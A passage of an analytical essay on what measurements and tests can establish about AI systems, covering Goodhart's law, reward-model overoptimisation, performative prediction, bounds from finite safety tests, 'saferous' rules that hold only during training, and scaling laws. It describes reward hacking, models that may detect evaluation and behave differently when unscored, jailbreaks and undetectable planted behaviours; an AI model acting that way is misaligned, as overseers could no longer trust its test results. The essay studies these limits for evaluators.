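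Now suppose that the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If the probability density of an error of size *x* falls off as 1/x⁴, an option that scores 10 might have a goal value of 5 and an error of 5, or a goal value of 0 and an error of 10. The larger error is only 16 times less likely than the smaller one, while a goal value of 5 is about 268,000 times less likely than a value of 0. The combination with the larger error is therefore about 17,000 times more probable, so an outstanding score is evidence of a large error and hardly any evidence of a high goal value.

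*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results for several cases of this model, still assuming that the goal and the error are independent.

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Effect of ever stricter selection on *M* |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, while its correlation with *M* falls very slowly towards zero |
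| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than the goal | *M* becomes an almost perfect guide |
| Power law | Power law, thicker tail than the goal | The correlation between *M* and the goal turns negative |

With an exponential error, the probability that an option with goal value *g* scores more than *m* is proportional to e^(−λ(m − g)), which equals e^(−λm) × e^(λg). Once *m* exceeds 1, raising it shrinks this probability by the same proportion for every *g*, so stricter selection no longer raises the average goal value of the options that remain.

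With a power-law error, stricter selection can do harm. If the density of the error falls as 1/x^β, options with goal value *g* that pass a high threshold *m* have an average score of

m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

Among options that pass the threshold, those with a lower goal value *g* have a higher average score, so a higher score suggests a lower goal value. An option with a lower goal value needs a larger error to pass, and larger power-law errors tend to exceed the required amount by more. With β at 3.5 and a threshold of 10, passing options have an average score of 16.7 if their goal value is 0 and 16 if it is 1.

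El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough warning from their results for heavy-tailed errors. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, it may not be safe to select more strictly than the top half, and safely selecting the top 1% may require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on the distributions. In their example where the goal also followed a power law, selection became harmful only at about one in four million, although the error was as small relative to the goal as in the earlier cases. They also construct a worst case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, yet selection drives the goal towards minus infinity because the error has a thicker tail where the goal is worse.

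The assumption that goal and error are independent may not hold. For example, human raters may overrate bad answers more than good ones if the bad answers flatter them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and revises the vocabulary. Under its definitions, Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The earlier paper used "strong" for any case in which further selection harms the goal. Its case of a uniform goal with a power-law error was therefore strong, but it is weak under the new definitions because the goal falls back only to its average.

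For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence does not change the kind of outcome, provided that the goal varies more than the error. Write *a* for the variance of the goal, *b* for that of the error and *c* for their covariance. Under strict selection the goal grows in proportion to

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m,

so the law is benign. The proviso about variances matters. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the coefficient is −0.25, and the goal falls as the measure rises although nothing has a heavy tail. In AI this would correspond to a scorer whose errors are large and favour the worst answers.

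Their other result concerns a goal that cannot fall below zero and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection drives the goal to zero, which is the strong form of the law. Surprisingly, it does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling a high threshold divides the average goal by about four when the tail parameter is 3, and by about eight when it is 4. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing how the error depends on the goal, as well as how thick the tail is. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that in practice people can observe neither the goal nor the error. A developer can therefore learn from the theorems what to worry about, but not which case a particular scorer falls under.

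### How far developers can push a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They studied reward models, which stand in for human raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Measuring the harm directly would have required a great many human judgements, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called "gold", as the true standard. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers according to which answer it scored higher. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, as proxies. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

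They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the model using *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

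In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The fitted curves for the gold score were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Take the first curve with the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25. It peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.

| Answers sampled (*n*) | Distance *d* | Gold score |
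|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. The gold score would return to its starting value of zero at *d* = 4, or about 24 million answers.

The link between a high reward and a good answer fails here, but it fails in a regular way. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies did less harm, and α and β for best-of-n sampling changed smoothly with proxy size, so the researchers could predict the peak for a given proxy. A language model with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

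The shape of the curves also helps to identify a mechanism. If the proxy's errors had been independent and normal, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, as in the simple model above. It fell instead, and Gao and colleagues think the extremal mechanism was mainly responsible. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. The experiment also measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, a stand-in for human judgement that may itself differ from what people want.

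One common safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence, which discourages the trained model from moving far from its starting point. In Gao's experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024, in a result summarised by Majka and El-Mhamdi, that the penalty cannot guarantee safety when rewards have a heavy tail. In that case, there is always some version of the model that earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a low true reward while incurring little penalty. The result proves only that such a model exists, but it means that Gao's 2022 curves should not be used as a general safety margin for new kinds of reward.

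### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the examples so far, somebody used a regularity to select or control, but simply announcing one can also change behaviour. An August 2023 Econlib post gives the example of forecasters who predict a recession, which the central bank then tries to prevent because it has read their forecast. Weather forecasters do not have this problem. The post compares this with a complaint by the AI critic Gary Marcus, who suspected that developers had trained GPT-4 on the failures that critics published, making those failures hard to study. A reader replied that learning from mistakes is the whole point of education. That is fair if the model also improves on new cases of the same kind, but either way the published claim about its failure is out of date.

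A public forecast can be reliable even when people respond to it, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954. Suppose that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers the candidate's share by half a point, because some supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60% would then produce a result of 55%, but a forecast of 56.7% would produce a result of 56.7%.

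More generally, let R(f) be the result that follows the publication of forecast *f*. A correct forecast is one for which R(f) = f. If results must lie between 0 and 100, then R(f) cannot be below *f* when *f* is 0 or above it when *f* is 100. If R also changes without jumps, it must equal *f* somewhere in between. (With several quantities to forecast at once, the same conclusion follows from a fixed-point theorem in topology.)

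Without the condition about jumps, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose the candidate's supporters relax if a forecast puts their side above 50%, so that the result is 45% after any such forecast and 55% after any other. Then no public forecast can be correct. The theorem also does not help a forecaster who does not know R, since it shows only that a correct forecast exists.

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described an agent that has two options and wants above all to defy prediction, so it does whatever the predictor says it will not do. Scriven argued that keeping the prediction secret would not prevent this, because an agent with the same information and computing ability as the predictor could work out the prediction for itself and then do the opposite.

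David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both sides could finish their calculations. To predict the agent, the predictor has to work through the agent's reasoning, which includes a calculation of what the predictor will say. The agent, in turn, has to work through the predictor's reasoning. For any given agent there might be a predictor with enough time to succeed, and for any given predictor an agent with enough time to defy it, but it does not follow that both can have enough time in the same contest. On their account, Scriven's argument does not prove that the agent is unpredictable, because the outcome depends on who can compute more.

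The developer of a language model can often predict its output by running an exact copy on the same input with randomness in the output switched off. But if the developer then adds the prediction to the input, the model receives an input on which the copy was not tested. A model trained to contradict predictions about itself could still make every announced prediction false.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a slower process, which he called a looping effect, that needs no explicit forecast. When experts classify people, for example as having a certain disorder, those people may change how they see themselves and how they behave, until the experts have to revise their description. Quarks, by contrast, do not respond to what physicists call them. Something similar to looping might happen with language models, because descriptions of AI can enter the text on which developers train later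 models.

### When repeated forecasting settles

Machine learning systems often make a prediction, collect new data and then retrain. A lender's model, for instance, may influence who receives a loan and on what terms, and so who repays. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this situation in 2020 under the name performative prediction. As Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, explain, the framework replaces a fixed distribution of data with one, D(f), that depends on the deployed predictor *f*. The quantity to minimise is the expected loss on the data that the predictor itself brings about,

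PR(f) = E[ℓ(f, z)], with z drawn from D(f).

A predictor is stable if retraining it on the data that result from its deployment would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable predictor if the loss meets certain conditions and the data change little enough when the predictor changes.

An example with a single number shows why the strength of the response matters. Suppose that outcomes average

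10 + e × (the last forecast),

where *e* measures how strongly people respond, and that the forecaster always publishes the latest average as the next forecast. If *e* is 0.5 and the first forecast is 10, the outcomes average 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and they settle at 20. A forecast of 20 brings about an average of 20, so the forecaster has no reason to change it. An observer who arrived at this point would see an accurate and apparently well-founded regularity. But the figure of 20 exists only because of the forecasts, and if they ceased the average would drop to 10.

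If *e* is −1.5, people react against the forecast and overdo it. A correct forecast still exists, since a forecast of 4 gives 10 − 6 = 4. But if the forecaster starts at 5, the outcomes in successive rounds average 2.5, 6.25, 0.625 and about 9.1, and the distance from 4 grows by half each round. The theorem about correct forecasts still holds, but repeated forecasting never reaches the correct forecast unless it starts there. With squared error as the loss, the process settles only if *e* lies between −1 and 1.

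The forecaster can reach a correct forecast by adjusting more cautiously. If, after forecasting 5 and observing 2.5, the forecaster moves only 40% of the way towards the new figure, the next forecast is 4, which is correct. Any fraction below 80% eventually leads to the same forecast. So a correct forecast can still be attainable when the reaction against forecasts is strong, as long as that reaction stays the same.

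### Do optimisers destroy the patterns they exploit?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that optimisation is "self-undermining" in a world of other adaptive agents, because the harder a system exploits past patterns, the faster others adapt and make those patterns obsolete. In their opening scenario, set in 2027, rival AI booking systems learn to make phantom restaurant reservations. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and restaurants that are fully booked end up half empty.

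Under their formal definition, which is stricter than the slogan, a system is self-undermining if the change that would most improve its performance on historical data worsens its performance after deployment. They prove that this happens when other actors give their best response to the system, their responses change smoothly as the system changes, the system would gain from exploiting the pattern if they did not react, and their reactions harm it. The harm must also exceed the gain from exploitation. If a step towards greater exploitation would gain 1 unit without any reaction, a reaction that takes away 0.4 still leaves a gain of 0.6.

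The proof is sound, but its assumption that reactions harm the system already contains much of the conclusion. In Lucas's example of the tax credit, firms adapted to the policy and made it more effective. Several cases that Trivedi and colleagues cite also fail to meet their assumption. Pricing algorithms that adapt to one another have reached prices above the competitive level, which is bad for customers but profitable for the sellers who use them. People who rely on satellite navigation form weaker mental maps and so need it more. In both cases the system has changed the behaviour around it, and an old regularity may have disappeared, but this does not show that the system performs worse at its task. The contest between search engines and spammers fits the argument better, since pages built to exploit a ranking formula directly make the ranking worse.

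Trivedi and colleagues also expect the problem to grow with capability, since deeper exploitation gives others a stronger reason to adapt. A more capable system might also be better at predicting how others will adapt, but they reply that a new system creates situations with no precedent in its data, that others may react to being predicted, and that the number of possible joint reactions is too large to compute. These are serious obstacles to a complete forecast, but the cautious forecaster above did not need one and reached the right figure through small corrections, without knowing *e*. That method fails if people change *e* as they learn, which is Lucas's point applied to the reaction instead of the original behaviour. How quickly reactions change is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between spammers, who adapt to each new ranking formula, and legislatures.

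Trivedi and colleagues make a more modest claim in the same paper, and it has better support. A test on fixed data cannot measure a reaction that only deployment would provoke, so they recommend tests in which the other participants adapt to the system. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated what can go wrong without such tests. They drew 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each on a test that described the user's tastes correctly but underestimated how far those tastes would shift towards what the algorithm had already shown. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8 across all versions. The version with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best true score available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems, but they think it shows that the danger cannot be ruled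 out where algorithms and users influence each other.

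## What a finite set of tests can establish

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests to see whether a model gives dangerous advice, and the model passes them all. What this establishes depends on how the developer chose the tests. In the most favourable case, the developer drew them independently and at random from the same population of requests that users will send.

### Zero failures in n trials

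Let *p* be the share of requests in that population on which the model fails. The probability of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in this rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who may have seen no disasters from an operation only because they have not yet performed it often enough. It works well for *n* above 30. For 3,000 tests, the bound is one failure in 1,000. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

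The expected number of failures in use is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to language models. At a million uses a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce 1,000 failures a day, and passing all of the 3,000 tests does not rule out this rate. The developer would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day.

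In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce an unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, and they used that trend to forecast rare failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

The 3/n bound covers only the failures that somebody detects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007), a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the developer's graders notice only half of all failures, the bound for 3,000 tests with no detected failures rises from one in 1,000 to one in 500.

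Repeated trials can also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The stress tests of repeated inference collected 9,000 outputs from each model, but used only 90 prompts. If every output had been clean, the developer could have used *n* = 9,000 in the formula to bound the failure rate on those 90 prompts. For new prompts, the relevant *n* would be 90, and up to 3.3% of them might still provoke failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) mentions a related problem in tests of AI agents, where several attempts may succeed or fail together because they share a hidden cause.

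### When someone chooses the cases or trains on the test

People who want dangerous advice choose their requests deliberately rather than at random. Suppose one request in a million gets past the model's safeguards. Random testing has about a 0.3% chance of finding such a request in 3,000 tries, and ordinary traffic of a million requests a day would produce about one failure a day. But if somebody publishes a request that works, everyone who wants the advice can send it, and the failure rate among those people may approach 100%. The bound was correct for the original population of requests, but it doesn't apply to the new population the attackers have created.

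Training on the test breaks a different premise of the calculation, that a model with a high failure rate would probably have failed at least one test. If the developer trained the model on the 3,000 test items until it passed them all, the model would have a clean record whatever its failure rate elsewhere. The probability of that record would be 1 instead of (1 − p)ⁿ for every value of *p*, so the record could not rule out any of them.

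Choosing the best scorer among many similar models has a milder version of the same effect, because it selects partly for luck. If each of fifty versions fails on one request in 1,000, each has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so the chance that at least one passes them all is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Developers who reuse a test set to choose between models run this risk even if no model trains on it.

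A bound on the failure rate covers only the kind of failure that was tested. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates written descriptions into a formal engineering language, using an automatic checker to guide its revisions. All 604 cases eventually passed the checker, which puts an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate for cases drawn from the same mixture. But because the system revised its output to satisfy the checker, this bound does not limit how often an output that passes misrepresents what the writer meant.

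### Green emeralds and safe models

Even tests chosen honestly at random come from particular times and conditions, and their results can fit generalisations that disagree about other cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) gives his definition: an object is grue if someone observes it before a certain future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first examined after *t*.

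*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains that "green" can be defined by reference to a time just as "grue" can, so mentioning a time is no reason to reject "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue before *t*, green afterwards) would define green as "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards". Goodman preferred "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to classify things and make predictions, but its entrenchment may be just an accident of history.

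Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an AI version. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding when people use the model. They call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. A developer who trained a model on safe responses also trained it on saferous ones, since during training they were the same responses. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, amount to introducing such a condition.

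*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. During evaluation, the grid has blue guardrails and the agent keeps to the safe path. Without the guardrails, an agent whose behaviour depends on them takes a shortcut through the lava. A test with the guardrails cannot distinguish this agent from one that always avoids lava.

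More tests of the same sort do not help, and Bayes' rule shows why:

new odds of safe to saferous = old odds × P(results | safe) / P(results | saferous).

While E holds, each result has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change, even after the three million clean tests that would satisfy the 3/n bound.

Ebtekar and colleagues also show the size of the gap by counting. Suppose a rule assigns one of the numbers 0 to 18 to each of the numbers 0 to 18, and gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. There are 19¹⁶ rules that fit these three observations. The obvious one returns its input, and so gives 0 for 0, but exactly 19¹⁵ of the rules give each possible answer for 0. Even after someone has checked every input except 0, 19 rules remain, one for each answer. The data alone give no reason to prefer one answer over another for an unchecked input,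 so any preference has to come from something other than the data.

Testers can rule out rival explanations that depend on a particular condition by varying that condition, though they have to think of it first. Removing the guardrails, for example, would immediately expose the agent in the grid. Background theory can suggest which conditions to test and which to dismiss. Mineralogists know that an emerald's colour comes from traces of certain metals, and they know of nothing that would change this at time *t*. Knowing how the developer trained a model can help in the same way. A rule involving a certain date would be more plausible if the assistant in the training set behaved differently after that date, and less plausible, though still possible, if a search found no such pattern.

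*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that this treatment does not work for one condition, which is whether anything scores the model's behaviour. More tests add only scored episodes, so unscored operation remains unsampled. If the developer trains on logs of real conversations, these become scored episodes too, and a model could adapt to whatever feature marks them. The argument is serious for models that can tell when they are being evaluated. It is weaker if the developer chooses conversations at random after they finish and the model could not have known from anything in them which would be chosen. Those conversations are a random sample of actual use, and the 3/n bound applies to use in the period sampled.

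### Why sound inferences may not join up

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, turns Goodman's riddle into a procedure for checking claims about AI. He defines a projection as the extension of an interpretation, prediction or explanation from specified observations to unobserved cases. A projection is projectible if it is sufficiently warranted for a stated target and use. Projectibility is therefore a property of a particular inference, and calling a benchmark "projectible" has no definite meaning unless a target is named. For example, high scores in law, mathematics and coding fit the hypothesis that a model is generally capable, but they also fit the hypothesis that it does well when a task is short and supplies everything needed for the answer. Adding a fourth subject with tasks of the same kind would not distinguish between these hypotheses.

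Claims about deployed systems usually need several projections in a row, often from studies by different people. Reynolds points out that warrant for each step does not give warrant for the whole:

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ after C₁).

Separate findings can all be true and still not support the conclusion drawn from them. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a product built on the model. These findings do not establish that the reviewed memos are sound. If the product misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers do not search for missing cases, one memo in five is defective.

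To expose such gaps, Reynolds asks evaluators to describe both ends of each projection by five features: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The end of one projection must match the start of the next in all five, or someone must supply evidence to bridge the difference.

Matching descriptions may still not be enough. Suppose one study finds fewer defects in drafts from systems with higher benchmark scores, and another finds that lawyers remove 90% of the defects from drafts by the same systems on the same requests. Multiplying the two results to predict the quality of the final memos is safe if the lawyers do equally well with every system's drafts, but high-scoring systems may make errors that are harder to see. The following invented figures fit both studies.

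| | Low-scoring system | High-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per 100 drafts | 40 | 10 |
| Defects that lawyers remove | 39 | 6 |
| Defects left, if lawyers removed 90% from each | 4 | 1 |
| Defects actually left | 1 | 4 |

The lawyers remove 45 of the 50 defects (90%), but the system with the better benchmark score produces the worse memos. Let *B* be the benchmark score, *D* the draft defect and *Z* the final outcome. The prediction requires P(Z | D, B), but the review study provides only P(Z | D).

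Reynolds's main example is an Ontario law firm considering an AI product to draft research memos on employment law, which lawyers then review line by line. The firm freezes the whole arrangement, including the model, the legal database and the review instructions. It then tests this arrangement on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about reasonable notice of dismissal, all from later files not used in development. The product also writes a second draft for each request after testers add similar but irrelevant cases to the search results. Before seeing any results, the firm decides to accept a use only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and no final memo contains a citation that doesn't lead to a source. Reynolds made up the results to show how the audit works.

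| Requests | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on final rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination, ordinary search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Below 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Below 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice, ordinary search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Above 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Above 8.41% | Defeated |

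With only 200 cases, one more defective memo would change the result for termination requests from "supported" to "unresolved". The firm cannot pool the two termination rows to get a narrower bound for the altered searches. It also cannot assume that the supported result applies to a later version of the model, because it has not tested one.

The study also does not show whether the developer's benchmark score predicts defects. The firm tested only one product, so the score is the same for all 400 requests and cannot explain why some memos are defective and others sound. To test the score's predictive value, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests. The firm's own results replace the benchmark as grounds for its decision, but they do not confirm the benchmark.

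The gap between what a product contains and what it does has already caused problems in practice. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved material from trusted databases. Reynolds cites a preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

The audit depends on somebody listing the differences that might matter, and Reynolds accepts that the list may be incomplete. An evaluator could also narrow a failing claim until it passes. Reynolds has not yet tested whether people who use the audit make better decisions. The most important limitation for systems under optimisation pressure is that the audit does not model how a system or its users adapt, although evaluators can use it to reopen a claim after either changes.

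### What behaviour reveals about a changed environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer with unlimited data from one environment could predict an AI's behaviour. They consider an AI that acts as if it had an internal model of causes and effects and chose the decision that model rates best. They assume the AI is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the observed environment. The observer knows the statistics of the situations, decisions and outcomes there, including the measure of success the AI pursues, but cannot look inside the AI.

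After the environment changes, the AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better under every internal model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure, coded 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. Patients fall into five equally common groups, but the observer sees only the overall proportions and cannot tell which group a patient belongs to. The AI is about to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Two internal models fit the same data, and the table shows the outcomes each implies, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

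| Group | Original blood pressure | Original outcome, A / B | Pressure fixed at 1, model 1, A / B | Pressure fixed at 1, model 2, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

An AI with model 1 would choose B for the new patients, and an AI with model 2 would choose A. The models agree about groups 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They disagree about the other three groups because nobody has seen how those patients respond at a blood pressure of 1.

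The data still narrow the range of B's possible advantage over A in the AI's model, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Among patients whose pressure was already 1, B succeeds where A fails for one group in five, which gives B an advantage of 0.2. The remaining 60% of patients could raise or lower this by up to 0.6. Because the range includes zero, the observer can rule out neither treatment, and the AI is not even weakly predictable.

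In a simple case like this one, B must be better if its observed advantage among patients already in the new condition is larger than the share of patients who are not in that condition. If 80% of patients had a blood pressure of 1 and contributed an advantage of 0.4, B would be ahead by at least 0.2 whatever happened with the other 20%. An observer can therefore predict more when the new environment resembles situations that were common in the old one.

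More patients of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.2 more precise, but unlike the 3/n bound, the range from −0.4 to 0.8 would not shrink. Data from a different environment, such as an experiment that sets some patients' blood pressure, could narrow the range, as could knowledge of the causal structure. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that the causes of blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the data.

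Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's predictions may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the lower end falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the AI pursues a goal of its own and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the measured outcome, the lower end falls to −1 and the data become useless for this purpose. A language model might not act on any stable model of causes and effects, and then the observer loses another constraint.

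### Possible models and likely ones

Theorists have also proved that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, a model's maker can plant some behaviours that no efficient testing will find.

One could reply that these results show only that such models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. Bellot and colleagues present two internal models that fit the same behaviour, but do not claim that an AI would be equally likely to learn either. The count of 19¹⁵ rules for each answer gives every rule equal weight, but a learning method does not choose among them at random. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that any method that predicts better than chance must favour some rules from the start. If training favours short rules, it should favour "respond safely" over "respond safely while E holds and dangerously otherwise".

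The reply is correct about what the theorems prove, but it depends on knowing what training favours. Which rule is shorter depends on the language used to describe it, as with "green" and "grue". Ordinary training also sometimes produces rules that depend on an irrelevant condition. Ebtekar and colleagues cite image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by whether the background contains water. Nobody had to plant this rule, because in photographs where water birds usually appear on water, the background is a good guide to the answer. Further tests on similar photographs would keep confirming the rule.

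## Measurements across many training runs: scaling laws

Researchers can find out partly by experiment which models ordinary training tends to produce. They can train many models that differ only in size or amount of data, and look for a relation between these quantities and the loss. The scaling laws they have found this way are the strongest candidates for laws in the study of AI. Developers use them to choose a model's size before training it.

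### One formula and one prediction

The most common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where *L* is the loss on text that the model has not seen, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because even the best possible forecaster cannot be certain which word comes next. The other two terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data. The coefficients *A* and *B* set the size of these penalties, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink.

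Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted this formula to 240 published results and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, a = 0.3473 and b = 0.3672. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, these constants give

L = 1.817 + 0.358 + 0.354 = 2.53.

The first row of the table repeats this prediction, and the others show what happens as the model or its data grow.

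| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.358 | 0.354 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.161 | 0.354 | 2.33 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.161 | 0.152 | 2.13 |
| Unlimited | 20 billion | 0 | 0.354 | 2.17 |

A loss of 2.53 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 8%, taking the geometric mean over all positions. At 2.13 the probability is about 12%, and at the floor *E* it would be 16%. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so the model in the third row took a hundred times as much computation as the one in the first. The third row's model also has a lower loss than the fourth's, so no increase in size alone could make up for training on only 20 billion tokens.

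### How the published constants changed

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported scaling laws for language models in which the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as computation to the power 0.27. Under these laws, a developer with a hundred times the computation should use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as many tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, each by a factor of ten in this example. Their result became known as Chinchilla, after their model.

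Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced most of this disagreement with very small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The result depended on whether they counted the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. When they left these out, the exponent for model size was 0.74, close to Kaplan's. When they included them, model size and data grew at nearly the same rate. The two groups had disagreed partly because they measured model size differently.

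Hoffmann's constants are also in dispute. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed his data and obtained a data exponent of 0.37, where he had reported 0.28. The difference matters for extrapolation because a thousandfold increase in data shrinks the data penalty by a factor of 13 with an exponent of 0.37, but by a factor of only 7 with 0.28.

Barkeshli and colleagues go further and doubt the formula itself. They fitted it to 80% of the Chinchilla results and tested it on the rest, using 20 random splits. General-purpose regression methods had about half the formula's error on the held-out results. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size, the data exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, but the formula assumes a single value. They also warn against leaving out *E*, as some earlier work did, because this can halve the estimated exponent. A power law with a floor is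 a well-supported description of how loss falls, but its constants are less certain than the smooth curves suggest.

### Deriving an exponent from the text

The fitted formula, like Haavelmo's relation between throttle and speed, does not show what would change it. A derivation of the exponents could show this. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers one for the data exponent, for models limited by data rather than by size or computation.

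They start from how far back in a text a model can find useful clues. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as n^(−c). In a sample of *D* tokens, random noise in the measured correlations shrinks as D^(−1/2). A correlation is detectable only while it exceeds the noise, so the greatest useful distance grows as

n* ∝ D^(1/(2c)).

Longer contexts also make the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty approaches its limit as n^(−g), and putting *n** in place of *n* gives

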